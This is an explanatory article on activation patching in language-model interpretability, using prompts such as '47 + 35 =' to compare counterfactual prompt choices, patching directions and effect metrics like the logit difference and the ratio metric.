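# Activation patching on arithmetic tasks: choosing counterfactual prompts, metrics and patching methods

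## How activation patching works on an arithmetic prompt

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a language model an answer depends on. An experimenter runs the model on one prompt and saves the numbers that some part of it produces, then runs the model on a different prompt and overwrites the same part's output with the saved numbers. If the answer changes, that part carried information that affects the answer. The technique is used in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to explain what a neural network does from its internal computation. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation, though some authors reserve those names for particular variants.

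### Inside the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has one token for each whole number from 0 to 1,000, so the prompt "47 + 35 =" is four tokens. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) used bare prompts of this form.

The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector. The running total at a given token position is the residual stream, and two kinds of component write into it. Attention heads copy information from one position to another, and in GPT-style models they copy only forwards: the position of 35 can receive something from the position of 47, never the reverse. MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) transform whatever is already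 at a position, one position at a time, and the individual units inside them are neurons. Leaving out a normalisation step, the residual stream at position t after layer l is

$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + a_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)}$$

where a is the summed output of the layer's attention heads and m is the output of its MLP. Follow the sum all the way down, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do in their survey of the field, and the residual stream turns out to be the initial vector plus everything that any component has added so far. That is convenient for patching, because an experimenter can swap one term of the sum and leave the others alone.

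The answer comes from the last position. After the final layer the model converts the residual stream at "=" into a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding 1 to only the logit of 82 multiplies the odds of 82 by about 2.7, while adding 1 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

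### The three runs

Patching needs a second prompt. Take "21 + 58 =", which has the same number of tokens, so that every activation in one run has a counterpart in the other. "47 + 35 =" is the original prompt, the one whose processing wants explaining, with answer r = 82. "21 + 58 =" is the counterfactual prompt, with answer r' = 79. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the procedure as three runs, which on this pair go as follows:

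1. Run the model on "47 + 35 =" and store its activations, meaning the vectors that its components produce along the way.
2. Run the model on "21 + 58 =" without interfering, and record the logits. A competent model answers 79.
3. Run the model on "21 + 58 =" again. When the computation reaches one chosen component at one chosen position, say the MLP of layer 20 at "=", replace its output with the vector stored in step 1. Let the rest of the computation proceed and record the logits.

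The table illustrates the comparison with hypothetical figures. The last column is the logit difference, the logit of r minus the logit of r'.

| Run | Logit of 82 | Logit of 79 | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "47 + 35 =", untouched | 17 | 11 | +6 |
| "21 + 58 =", untouched | 10 | 16 | −6 |
| "21 + 58 =", one activation from "47 + 35 =" | 14 | 15 | −1 |

The patched model still answers 79. But patching one vector moved the logit difference by 5, out of the 12 that separate the two unpatched runs, so the MLP evidently carried a good deal of the information that distinguishes the two sums.

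Older techniques overwrite a component with zeros or with random noise, and the model may then misbehave simply because it has never met such values. The vector in step 3 is one that the model really does produce on an ordinary sum. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, cite this as the usual argument for taking replacement values from a counterfactual prompt. (It is not a complete guarantee. The vector is genuine, but the combination of that vector with the rest of the "21 + 58 =" run may never occur in normal use.)

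### Restoring and disrupting

The three runs above work in the restoring direction, also known as denoising, in which the model processes the counterfactual prompt and receives an activation from the original. The disrupting direction, or noising, swaps the roles of the two prompts. Nikankin and colleagues used noising. They ran "226 − 68 =" and inserted activations from a random prompt such as "21 + 17 =".

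A large effect in the restoring direction means that the activation was sufficient, in that setting, to bring back 82 even though everything else came from "21 + 58 =". In the disrupting direction, it means that the activation was necessary, because the model loses 82 without it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two directions are not symmetric, which is easy to illustrate with addition.

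Suppose that one attention head carries the first operand to the "=" position, a second head carries the second operand, and later layers add the two. If only the first head is restored in the counterfactual run, the later layers receive 47 and 58, and the model answers 105. Someone checking only whether the answer returns to 82 would conclude that the head doesn't matter. If the same head is disrupted in the original run, the later layers receive 21 and 35, the model answers 56, and the head appears necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this arrangement as an AND gate, where disrupting one head at a time identifies both inputs but restoring one at a time identifies neither.

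Redundancy has the opposite effect. Suppose two heads each signal a carry out of the units column, later layers act on either signal, and the counterfactual prompt involves no carry. Restoring either signal is enough to produce the carry, so disrupting only one changes nothing. This is an OR gate, and some real models behave similarly because they have backup heads that become active when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. A small effect from disrupting a component is therefore weak evidence that the component does nothing.

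When both prompts are ordinary additions, the experimenter decides which one is the original. Running "21 + 58 =" with an activation from "47 + 35 =" counts as restoring if 47 + 35 is the original prompt and as disrupting if 21 + 58 is, though the run is the same. The only difference is whether the experimenter looks for the arrival of 82 or the loss of 79. The logit difference combines the two effects. In the run that ends in 105, it would climb from −6 to somewhere near 0 even though 82 never came close to being the model's top answer. Neel Nanda makes a related point in *how to think about activation patching*: on a symmetric pair, wiping out all the logits recovers half of the difference. If the logit difference is averaged over many random pairs, each taken in both orders, the restoring and disrupting results are the same apart from the sign. The choice of direction matters much more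 when the two prompts differ in kind, as when only one has a carry, or when the metric tracks only one of the two answers.

### Where the method comes from

Activation patching uses an idea from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In the standard example, a drug affects patients' health directly, and also indirectly by giving them headaches that lead them to take aspirin, which has its own effect. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables. They gave GPT-2 the sentence "The nurse said that", changed "nurse" to "man", and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. To measure one neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set that neuron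 to the value it takes for "man", which would now be called a patch in the disrupting direction.

An experimenter can run the same prompt through a model under any intervention and compare the results exactly. This isn't possible in a drug trial, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) brought the approach to arithmetic, using questions such as "How much is 47 plus 35?". Testing each neuron separately is impractical in a model with billions of parameters, so they patched the whole output of an MLP or attention layer at one position, in the restoring direction, and traced a route from the operands to late MLPs at the last token. More recently, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) included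 patches between matched problems with opposite carries.

### From one patch to a map

A single patch tests one component at one position. Repeating it for every component and position gives a grid of effects, usually drawn as a heat map with layers on one axis and tokens on the other. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so a four-token prompt has 128 possible MLP patches and 4,096 possible attention-head patches. Each patch needs its own run of the model. Experimenters average the effects over many prompt pairs because any single pair has its own quirks. Nikankin and colleagues used 100 prompts for each operator.

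The resulting map shows only what differs between the two prompts. "47 + 35 =" and "21 + 58 =" are both additions written in numerals, and both call for a number next. A component that recognises the plus sign, or that raises the logits of all numbers together, does much the same thing in both runs, so swapping its output changes little and its cell stays dark, even if the component is essential to addition. This is intended, because a model does many things at once on any input and a closely matched pair cancels out most of them. A dark cell therefore means only that patching there found little difference between these two prompts.

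### Patching the residual stream or one component

An experimenter also has to decide what to overwrite. A patch to a component's output changes one term of the sum given earlier. If primes mark values from the "21 + 58 =" run, then inserting the original's MLP output m at layer l leaves the residual stream at

$$h_t'^{(l-1)} + a_t'^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)}$$

with everything except the last term still belonging to the counterfactual prompt. A residual-stream patch replaces the entire sum with the original's. It therefore inserts everything computed up to that layer at that position, including whatever attention heads have already brought in from elsewhere. The tutorial *Activation Patching the Residual Stream* (2025) recommends it as a first sweep, with the caveat that it shows where useful information is present and not which component produced it.

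Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, works through such a sweep on the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". The counterfactual changes only the second "John", to "Mary". In the early layers the whole effect is at the changed word. It moves around layers 7 and 8, and from then on it is at the last word. The start and end of this path were certain in advance, because the two runs differ only at the changed word before the first layer, and the model uses only the final position after the last layer. The informative results are the route in between and the layers where the effect moves. Nanda cautions that even these show only where the information about which name was repeated is carried, and not what the model computes with it.

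The addition pair behaves differently at the bottom of the map because two tokens change instead of one. Before the first layer, patching the residual stream at the first operand replaces the token 21 with 47, so the model computes 47 + 58. Patching at the second operand gives 21 + 35. Neither patch alone can restore 82, whereas a patch at "=" after the last layer always restores it completely. A residual-stream map for this pair should therefore look weaker on the left than on the right whatever the model does internally, so the faint cells are not evidence that the operands hardly matter. Changing one operand at a time avoids this problem.

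Component maps can miss an effect that is spread across many components. If twenty MLPs each add a little to the logit of 82, no single patch will have much effect, although a residual-stream patch after all of them restores the answer in full. Component maps can also overstate the role of late components. The output stored from an MLP in layer 25 reflects all the work that earlier layers did on "47 + 35 =", so it can restore the answer even if that MLP did little of the arithmetic. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with the residual stream and then moving to finer units.

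Researchers usually use activation patching to find a circuit, a subset of the model's components or the connections between them that carries out the task. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that remains when an experimenter replaces everything outside the circuit.

### Why arithmetic, and what makes it awkward

Arithmetic suits activation patching because every prompt has exactly one right answer, so nobody has to judge whether a completion is acceptable. Controlled pairs are also easy to generate. Mueller and colleagues enumerated all pairs of one- and two-digit numbers for addition and subtraction, which gave about 75,000 prompts. It is easy to change only one operand, only the operator, or both operands while keeping the sum at 82. Nikankin and colleagues also chose arithmetic because they wanted to know whether a model adds by a general algorithm or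 by memorising sums.

The model must be able to add. In tests by Mueller and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B got 96% of additions right, Gemma 2 2B got 65%, and GPT-2 Small got none. Even with capable models, experimenters commonly discard prompts the model answers wrongly, so the maps describe only successful arithmetic.

Patching is harder to interpret on arithmetic prompts, though, partly because they have so many possible answers. Only two names are serious candidates in the sentence about John and Mary, but hundreds of numbers could follow "47 + 35 =", so a patch that moves the model away from 79 may lead it to 105, 56 or some other number. For the same reason, a patch that specifically makes 82 more likely is strong evidence. Numbers also do not always fit into one token. The first LLaMA models split 82 into 8 and 2, so the answer has no single logit.

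Both operands and the operator determine the result, so the experimenter must choose which of them to change. Zhang and Nanda found that such a choice can affect which attention heads patching identifies. They used sentences like the one about John and Mary, for which GPT-2 Small has three known heads that copy the right name to the output. Patching missed at least two of these heads when they changed the repeated name, but nearly every version of the method found all three when they changed the other names instead.

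## Measuring the effect when the answer is one token

Each cell of a patching map holds one number, which measures how much a patch changes the model's output. The logit difference is one metric for this, but studies of arithmetic have used several others, and the choice can change which components stand out. The comparison is simplest when the whole answer is one token, because there are no separate digits to combine.

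### The formulas

In the restoring direction, P denotes the probabilities on "21 + 58 =" before patching, P* the probabilities after patching, and P₀ the probabilities in the unpatched run on "47 + 35 =". As before, r is 82 and r' is 79.

The most direct score is the change in the probability of the right answer:

$$P^*(r) - P(r)$$

Its logarithmic version, ln P*(r) − ln P(r), depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so going from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as going from 0.01 to 0.1.

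The logit difference is D = z(r) − z(r'), where z is a logit, and its effect is the change D* − D. Softmax divides every exponentiated logit by the same sum, so that sum drops out of any comparison between two tokens and D equals ln P(r) − ln P(r'). The effect can therefore be written with probabilities alone:

$$D^* - D = \big[\ln P^*(r) - \ln P(r)\big] + \big[\ln P(r') - \ln P^*(r')\big]$$

Some papers call this a log-probability difference. It is the same quantity.

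Zhang and Nanda always divide the change by the distance between the two unpatched runs, which gives the normalised logit difference:

$$\frac{D^* - D}{D_0 - D}$$

A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing and 1 means that it restored the original difference completely.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole distributions, so it takes in every token in the vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, P) = \sum_i P_0(i)\,\ln\frac{P_0(i)}{P(i)}$$

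The patching effect is the amount by which this distance shrinks, KL(P₀‖P) − KL(P₀‖P*).

Finally, Stolfo and colleagues introduced a score of their own for arithmetic, the ratio metric, which averages two relative changes:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(\frac{P^*(r)}{P(r)} - 1\right) + \left(\frac{P(r')}{P^*(r')} - 1\right)\right]$$

The first term grows when the patch makes 82 more likely, and the second when it makes 79 less likely.

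### Four patches under every score

Suppose a patch raises the probability of 82 from 0.001 to 0.02 and lowers that of 79 from 0.90 to 0.80. The probability change is 0.019. The two terms of the ratio metric are 0.02/0.001 − 1 = 19 and 0.90/0.80 − 1 = 0.125, which average to about 9.6. The logit difference rises by ln 20 + ln(0.90/0.80), or about 3.1.

The table adds three more hypothetical patches. To calculate the normalised score and the KL divergence, we assume that the model gives 82 a probability of 0.90 and 79 a probability of 0.001 on the original prompt, and that patching doesn't change the probabilities of the other tokens relative to one another.

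| Patch | Change in P(82) | Change in ln P(82) | Change in logit difference | Normalised | KL effect | Ratio metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 82 goes from 0.001 to 0.02, 79 from 0.90 to 0.80 | +0.019 | +3.00 | +3.11 | 0.23 | +2.8 | +9.56 |
| B: 82 goes from 0.0001 to 0.02, 79 from 0.90 to 0.80 | +0.0199 | +5.30 | +5.42 | 0.34 | +4.8 | +99.56 |
| C: 82 stays at 0.001, 79 goes from 0.90 to 0.04 | 0 | 0 | +3.11 | 0.23 | +0.2 | +10.75 |
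| D: 82 goes from 0.001 to 0.0001, 79 from 0.90 to 0.09 | −0.0009 | −2.30 | 0 | 0 | −1.9 | +4.05 |

After either patch A or patch B, the model gives 82 a 2% probability. The patches differ only in whether 82 was very unlikely or extremely unlikely beforehand. The change in probability is nearly the same for both, and the logit difference rises from 3.1 for A to 5.4 for B, but the ratio metric rises from about 10 to about 100.

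### Why the ratio metric produces a sharp peak

Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, two solved arithmetic problems followed by a third to complete. Operands ranged from 1 to 250 for addition and subtraction and from 1 to 23 for multiplication, because the model splits large numbers into several tokens. They drew 200 prompts and discarded those that GPT-J got wrong. For the counterfactual, they replaced both operands of the last problem with random numbers. They also tried adding noise to the operands. Then they patched one MLP layer at a time at the last token.

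Under the ratio metric, the results reproduced the pattern that Stolfo and colleagues had reported, with a very pronounced peak. The first term of the formula was usually much larger than the second, because P(r) in the denominator was tiny. A model given "21 + 58 =" assigns almost no probability to 82, and dividing by that near-zero probability magnifies any difference between layers. With noise, P(r) was usually not negligible, so the magnification was much smaller.

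A little algebra shows how strong the magnification is. Let a be the rise in ln P(r) and b the fall in ln P(r'). Then the change in logit difference is a + b, while

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{a} + e^{b}\right) - 1$$

The ratio metric is roughly an exponential of the logarithmic scores, so it keeps the peak in the same place but makes it much steeper. If patching one layer raises ln P(82) by 3 and patching the next raises it by 5, while P(79) barely changes, the second layer looks 1.7 times as important on the logarithmic scale and nearly 8 times as important under the ratio metric.

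When scores are averaged over prompt pairs, the choice of metric can also change which layer ranks first. In a hypothetical example with ten pairs and two layers, patching the first layer multiplies P(82) by 20 on every pair, which gives an average ratio score of 9.5 and an average rise in ln P(82) of 3.0. Patching the second layer does nothing on nine pairs but raises the probability of the right answer from 0.00001 to 0.02 on the tenth, which gives an average ratio score of about 100 and an average logarithmic score of 0.76. The ratio score puts the second layer far ahead because of a single pair, while the logarithmic score puts the first layer ahead by a factor of about four.

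Stolfo and colleagues repeated the GPT-J measurement with log probabilities and reached the same conclusions. The effect was again concentrated in the first MLP at the operand tokens and in attention and MLP layers at the last token. Nikankin and colleagues, who used the ratio metric on Llama 3 8B, likewise found that the most effective components stayed the same when they replaced probabilities with logits in the formula. These checks are good evidence for where the effects peak, but they don't validate the sizes of the peaks, so a ratio map isn't enough to conclude that one layer matters ten times as much as another.

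When Stolfo and colleagues add up effects over many MLPs, they compress the scale by summing ln(R + 1) instead of R. By that measure, the MLPs in the second half of GPT-J, at the last token, account for 40.2% of the total effect of all MLPs. The transformation turns the table's 9.56 and 99.56 into 2.4 and 4.6. But a logarithm taken after averaging over pairs cannot remove the influence of one extreme pair on the average.

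Nikankin and colleagues patched in the disrupting direction, where the formula swaps r and r'. With 21 + 17 as the counterfactual, the small denominator is the probability of answering 38 to "226 − 68 =", and it magnifies the result in the same way.

Patch D shows another problem. It makes both 82 and 79 ten times less likely, as might happen if the patch damaged the model and spread its probability over other tokens. The logit difference doesn't change, but the ratio metric is +4.05 because its second term rises by 9, while the first can fall by at most 1. Any patch that multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, up or down, gets a positive ratio score.

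### Small denominators in the normalised score

Normalising the logit difference also involves a division, here by the gap between the two unpatched runs. This gap is large when the model is confident about both sums and small when it barely prefers one answer to the other. If the gap is 0.1 and a patch moves the difference by 0.5, that pair scores 5 and can outweigh dozens of ordinary pairs in an average.

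Researchers usually deal with this by discarding pairs. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) filtered out pairs with small denominators before patching Qwen2.5-7B, which left 229 of 256 pairs in one task. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied how models count the letters in a word, where most answers are 1, 2 or 3. They kept a pair only if the gap exceeded 0.5 and the model favoured the right count on the original prompt. These filters are sensible, but they bias the sample towards problems the model finds easy. An experimenter can instead divide the average change by the average gap, which keeps every pair and gives none undue weight.

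Datta and colleagues then averaged their scores, weighting each by its own size so that weak effects would not dilute strong ones. Nine scores of 0.1 and one of 1.0 have an ordinary mean of 0.19 but a weighted mean of 0.57, so maps averaged in these two ways are not comparable.

### Components that lower the right answer

Some components make the correct answer less likely. In the sentence about John and Mary, for example, two attention heads in GPT-2 Small lower the logit of the correct name. A good metric should give such heads a clearly negative value, but the change in probability often cannot, because a probability already near zero can't fall much further.

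Zhang and Nanda traced one such failure. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. The right name had an average probability of 0.03 in the counterfactual run, so no patch could score below −0.03 on average. The detection threshold was −0.027, so a head had to remove almost all of that probability to be detected. One of the two heads scored −0.022 and went undetected, although they detected it with both logit difference and KL divergence. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original name fell to 0.0005. They then detected neither head using probability but still detected both using logit difference.

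Arithmetic pairs with two random operands resemble that last case. If 82 has a probability of 0.001 on "21 + 58 =", a head that makes it ten times less likely changes the probability by −0.0009, and a head that makes it ten times more likely changes it by +0.009. The two effects are equal in size on the logit difference, at −2.3 and +2.3, but the ratio metric gives −0.45 and +4.5. The ratio metric can never go below −1, so components that oppose the answer are practically invisible on a heat map whose colours run up to 100.

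*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, gives the same reason for using logits. After softmax, a demoted answer and an ordinary unlikely one both have probabilities near zero. The study also reports probabilities, because they distinguish a change specific to the answer from one that affects the whole vocabulary.

Probability also compresses effects at the top of the scale. In the disrupting direction, the probability of 82 might start at 0.90, so removing a component that opposed it can add at most 0.10. Switching to ln P(82) doesn't help, because log probability also flattens out as the probability approaches 1. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 takes a rise of 2.4 in the logit of 82 but adds only 0.1 to the log probability.

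Between these extremes, changes in probability exaggerate the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to one logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They prefer the logit difference because each component adds a vector to the residual stream, and the logit difference is a nearly linear function of that stream (a final normalisation step keeps it from being exactly linear). A component that adds 1 to the difference therefore gets about the same credit whatever the other components contribute.

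The choice of metric can change which token positions appear important. Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and compared the total effect at the last token of the landmark's name with the total at its middle tokens. The ratio was 4.33 when they scored by probability, which suggests that the last token dominates, but 1.22 when they scored by logit difference, which suggests that the middle tokens matter almost as much.

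Scores that only record whether the top answer changed are even more abrupt. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) includes one such score, the share of trials in which the model's most likely first token changes. If ten layers each contribute a tenth of what is needed to turn 79 into 82, patching any one of them leaves the answer at 79 and the score at zero. If nine tenths is already present from other sources, patching the layer that supplies the last tenth changes the answer, and that layer gets all the credit. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend these scores for confirming a finished circuit, where the question is whether the model gets the sum right, and advise against them for exploration.

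### What the logit difference cancels

Suppose that one attention head detects that a number should come next and raises the logits of all numbers by 2. The difference between the logits of 82 and 79 doesn't change, so the head scores zero. Zhang and Nanda consider this a major advantage of the metric. The head is useful, but it doesn't affect which number the model outputs, so researchers studying addition would normally want to exclude it.

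The change in probability includes any boost that a patch gives to all numbers equally. If numbers jointly hold half the probability before the patch, raising all their logits by 2 brings their share to 88% and multiplies P(82) by almost 1.8, even though the model is no better at addition. A well-matched pair of prompts usually prevents this, so the choice of metric matters mainly when the match is imperfect or when a patch disturbs the head indirectly.

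The drawback is that the logit difference cannot support any claim about how the model comes to answer with a number at all. It also doesn't distinguish a rise in the right answer from a fall in the wrong one. Patch C leaves the probability of 82 at 0.001 and lowers that of 79 from 0.90 to 0.04, with nearly all the remaining probability going to other tokens. Its logit difference rises by 3.11, exactly as much as in patch A, where the right answer became twenty times more likely. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this a particular danger in the restoring direction, because the counterfactual run starts with a high probability on r', and almost any damage to the model will lower it. They suggest looking at the two answers separately. In patch A, 82 contributes 3.00 of the rise and 79 contributes 0.12. In patch C, all 3.11 comes from 79.

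The KL divergence also distinguishes these two patches, with effects of 2.8 and 0.2, because it measures how close the patched output is to the output on "47 + 35 =", and patch C brings it hardly any closer. But it also counts changes unrelated to the sum, such as a shift between a number and a line break. It is not reliably better at finding components that oppose the answer, either. When Zhang and Nanda changed the repeated name in their prompts, the KL divergence detected both of the opposing heads in GPT-2 Small. When they changed the other names instead, it detected neither, but the logit difference detected both.

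*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that compares each distribution with the average of the two. With natural logarithms it cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, so no single prompt pair can dominate an average. But like the plain probability change, it barely distinguishes a starting probability of 0.001 from one of 0.0001. Under the table's assumptions, patches A and B both reduce it by about 0.07.

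The difference in probability, P(r) − P(r'), is also bounded, between −1 and 1. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports it alongside the logit difference for cases where neighbouring tokens take a disproportionate share of the probability. In patch A it rises by 0.119, but 0.100 of that comes from the drop in the probability of 79 and only 0.019 from the increase in the probability of 82, so this metric too reflects the loss of the old answer more than the recovery of the new one.

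### Which wrong answer to compare with

Because hundreds of numbers could follow "47 + 35 =", the logit difference depends on which wrong answer the experimenter picks.

The score usually compares 82 with r', the answer to the counterfactual prompt, because the model would output r' = 79 without the patch. This comparison fails when a patch produces a third answer, as when restoring only the first operand leads to 105, since the score doesn't measure that answer. Here the experimenter can predict the other likely answers, because they are the sums of mismatched operands, and can record the logits of 105 and 56 along with those of 82 and 79.

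Several studies outside arithmetic compare the right answer with more than one alternative. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, a model picks one of ten confidence levels, and the metric is the logit of the original level minus the mean logit of the other nine. Datta and colleagues subtract the mean logit of the two most likely wrong counts from that of the right count. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions and compares the change in the right option's logit with the change in the mean logit of all four options. This is meant to catch components that help by lowering the logits of wrong options, which a score based on the right option's logit alone would miss.

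These schemes work well with four or ten candidates, but less well for sums. Llama 3 8B has 1,000 single-token numbers, from 0 to 999, and most of them are implausible answers to "47 + 35 =". If a patch lowers the logits of 900 implausible answers by 1, the logit of 82 minus the mean logit of the 999 wrong answers rises by about 0.9, even though the probability of 82 has hardly changed. Using only the two most likely wrong answers avoids this problem, but those may be 79 and 78 before the patch and 81 and 83 after it, so the score would compare 82 with different numbers in the two runs. Fixing the list of wrong answers in advance is safer.

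Numerical closeness matters too, because models seem to approach an answer gradually. *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) examined what the MLPs of LLaMA2-7B contribute on "4 + 3 =". In layer 23, the neighbours 6 and 8 ranked near the top along with 7, and in later layers they declined while 7 stayed. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in Llama 3 8B that becomes active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of all the numbers in that range. On "226 − 68 =", it favours 158 over 38 but not over 160.

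Now suppose that a patch on the running example restores only the information that the answer is in the low eighties, and raises the logits of 80, 81, 82, 83 and 84 by 3 each:

| Rival used in the logit difference | Change caused by the patch |
|---|---|
| 79 | +3.00 |
| Mean of all 999 other numbers | +2.99 |
| 81 | 0 |

The first two scores suggest that the component supplies the answer. The third suggests that it does nothing. Both readings are wrong, and having the scores side by side reveals what the component actually does, which is to supply the rough size of the result. This costs no extra runs of the model, since every logit is available after each patch. (It is different from choosing a new counterfactual prompt with a closer answer, which would change the inserted activation as well.)

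### Dividing one logit by another

Adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the zero point of the logit scale is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale. Saying that one logit is 14% lower than another is therefore as meaningless as saying that 20 °C is twice as hot as 10 °C. The normalised logit difference avoids this problem because it divides one difference between logits by another, and the constant cancels in both. Two scores in the arithmetic literature do depend on the arbitrary zero point.

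One belongs to Nikankin and colleagues, who use it to measure the faithfulness of a circuit. They replace everything outside the circuit with average activations and divide the logit of the right answer by the largest logit of any token. Call this quotient N. Faithfulness is then

$$F = \frac{N_{\text{circuit}} - N_{\text{empty}}}{N_{\text{model}} - N_{\text{empty}}}$$

where "empty" means that they have replaced every component, and N for the full model is 1 because they keep only sums that it gets right. Take some hypothetical logits. With the circuit running alone, 82 has a logit of 14 and the top token has 15. With every component replaced, 82 has 4 and the top token has 8.

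| Constant added to every logit | N, circuit | N, empty | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.933 | 0.500 | 0.87 |
| +100 | 0.991 | 0.963 | 0.77 |
| −5 | 0.900 | −0.333 | 0.93 |

The probabilities are identical in all three rows, but faithfulness ranges from 0.77 to 0.93. (The constant would cancel if the largest logit were the same in the circuit run and the empty run.) The circuit also gets the sum wrong in all three rows, because some other token has a logit one higher than 82's and is therefore 2.7 times as likely. Nikankin and colleagues treat N as a proxy for accuracy, and readers might easily take a faithfulness of 0.87 to mean that the circuit gets most sums right.

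Nikankin and colleagues' headline result, an average faithfulness of 0.96, comes from experiments run in TransformerLens, an interpretability library. Heimersheim and Nanda note that by default the library shifts the logits so that their mean is zero. If Nikankin and colleagues kept that setting, the constant was at least set in the same way throughout, and another team using the library should get the same figure. But the figure would still depend on a software convention. Their check of the ratio metric with logits in place of probabilities has the same weakness, because that formula also divides by a logit. The share of sums that the circuit answers correctly, or the gap between the right logit and the best wrong one, would avoid this problem.

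The other score comes from Zhang and colleagues, who measured each attention head of LLaMA2-7B by the relative change in the logit of the right answer:

$$s = \frac{z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{original}}}{z_{\text{original}}}$$

They called a head "key" if s was below −5%, and one of the strongest, head 22 in layer 12, reached −14.0%. If the right answer's original logit was 20, this head lowered it by 2.8. If we add 20 to all the logits, the same change becomes −7%. If we add 40, it becomes −4.7%, and the head is no longer key. The numerator is also a problem, because a patch that lowered every logit by 2.8 would score −14% too, without changing the model's answers.

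The ranking of the heads is more robust than the percentages. On any one prompt, all the heads share the same original logit, so adding the same constant to the logit in every run rescales all their scores by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking, provided the original logit stays positive. Zhang and colleagues also tested the ranking using accuracy, which has no zero-point problem. Accuracy dropped sharply when they disabled the top-ranked heads and changed by at most about 2% when they disabled heads at random.

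## Measuring the effect when the answer is several tokens

Many models have no single token for 82. They output "8" and then "2", so an experimenter has to decide which of these predictions to score, and which first digit should be in the context when the model predicts the second.

### How tokenisers split numbers

A tokeniser is the fixed procedure that cuts text into tokens, and different models' tokenisers split numbers differently. Llama 3 keeps whole numbers of up to three digits as single tokens. The first LLaMA models, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 use one token per digit, so "47 + 35 =" takes six tokens in those models instead of four, not counting any tokens for spaces. GPT-J splits only larger integers, so Stolfo and colleagues kept its operands and results between 1 and 300.

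Splitting numbers into digit tokens affects the prompts as well as the answers. A patching map gains a column for each digit, so an experimenter can patch the 4 of 47 separately from the 7. But corresponding numbers in the two prompts must have the same number of digits. Replacing 47 with 21 works, but replacing it with 9 or 121 would shift every later token by one position.

Tokenisers that keep short numbers whole still split longer ones. Llama 3 splits 1234 into "123" and "4", so anyone who studies sums above 999 still has to choose how to measure the effect across several tokens.

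### Scoring only the next token

A model that uses one token per digit predicts only the first digit of the answer at "=". Suppose the counterfactual prompt is "47 + 38 =", with r' = 85. Both answers begin with "8", so the logit difference at the next token subtracts the logit of "8" from itself. This difference is zero before and after any patch, and the normalised version divides zero by zero.

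If the operands are spread evenly over 10 to 99, about 39% of random pairs of sums share a first digit, mostly because 60% of sums are 100 or more and therefore begin with 1. Keeping those pairs makes the whole map fainter, but discarding them removes every pair in which both sums have three digits.

When the first digits differ, the score measures only whether the answer starts correctly. A patch that turns 79 into 85 scores as well as one that turns 79 into 82.

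Scoring only the first answer token is sometimes justified. *Reason to Rote* (2025), a study of memorisation in language models, does this for its addition problems and gives evidence for the choice. Once the model had the correct first token, it produced the remaining digits correctly, even though it had never seen the right answer in training. The model either repeated something memorised or worked out the sum at the first token. Experimenters can run the same check on their own model before relying on first-token scores.

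### Keeping every number to one token

The simplest solution is to use only numbers that fit into one token, so that single-token metrics work unchanged. This is a minor limitation for GPT-J, since there are plenty of sums below 300. For LLaMA, Stolfo and colleagues had to restrict the results to single digits because they saw no good way to compare the probabilities of longer numbers.

Requiring a single-digit result severely restricts addition, because only 36 sums of two positive whole numbers qualify and none of them involves a carry. Stolfo and colleagues drew 50 pairs of prompts for each operation and question template, so the LLaMA sample must have repeated some sums. Subtraction and division are less restricted, since larger numbers can also give a one-digit answer, as in 91 − 84. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) also draws its numbers from 0 to 9 in experiments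 on Gemma 2 9B, where the model has to learn from worked examples to give an answer one higher than the true sum. Restricting the operands to single digits doesn't guarantee a single-digit answer, since 7 + 5 is 12.

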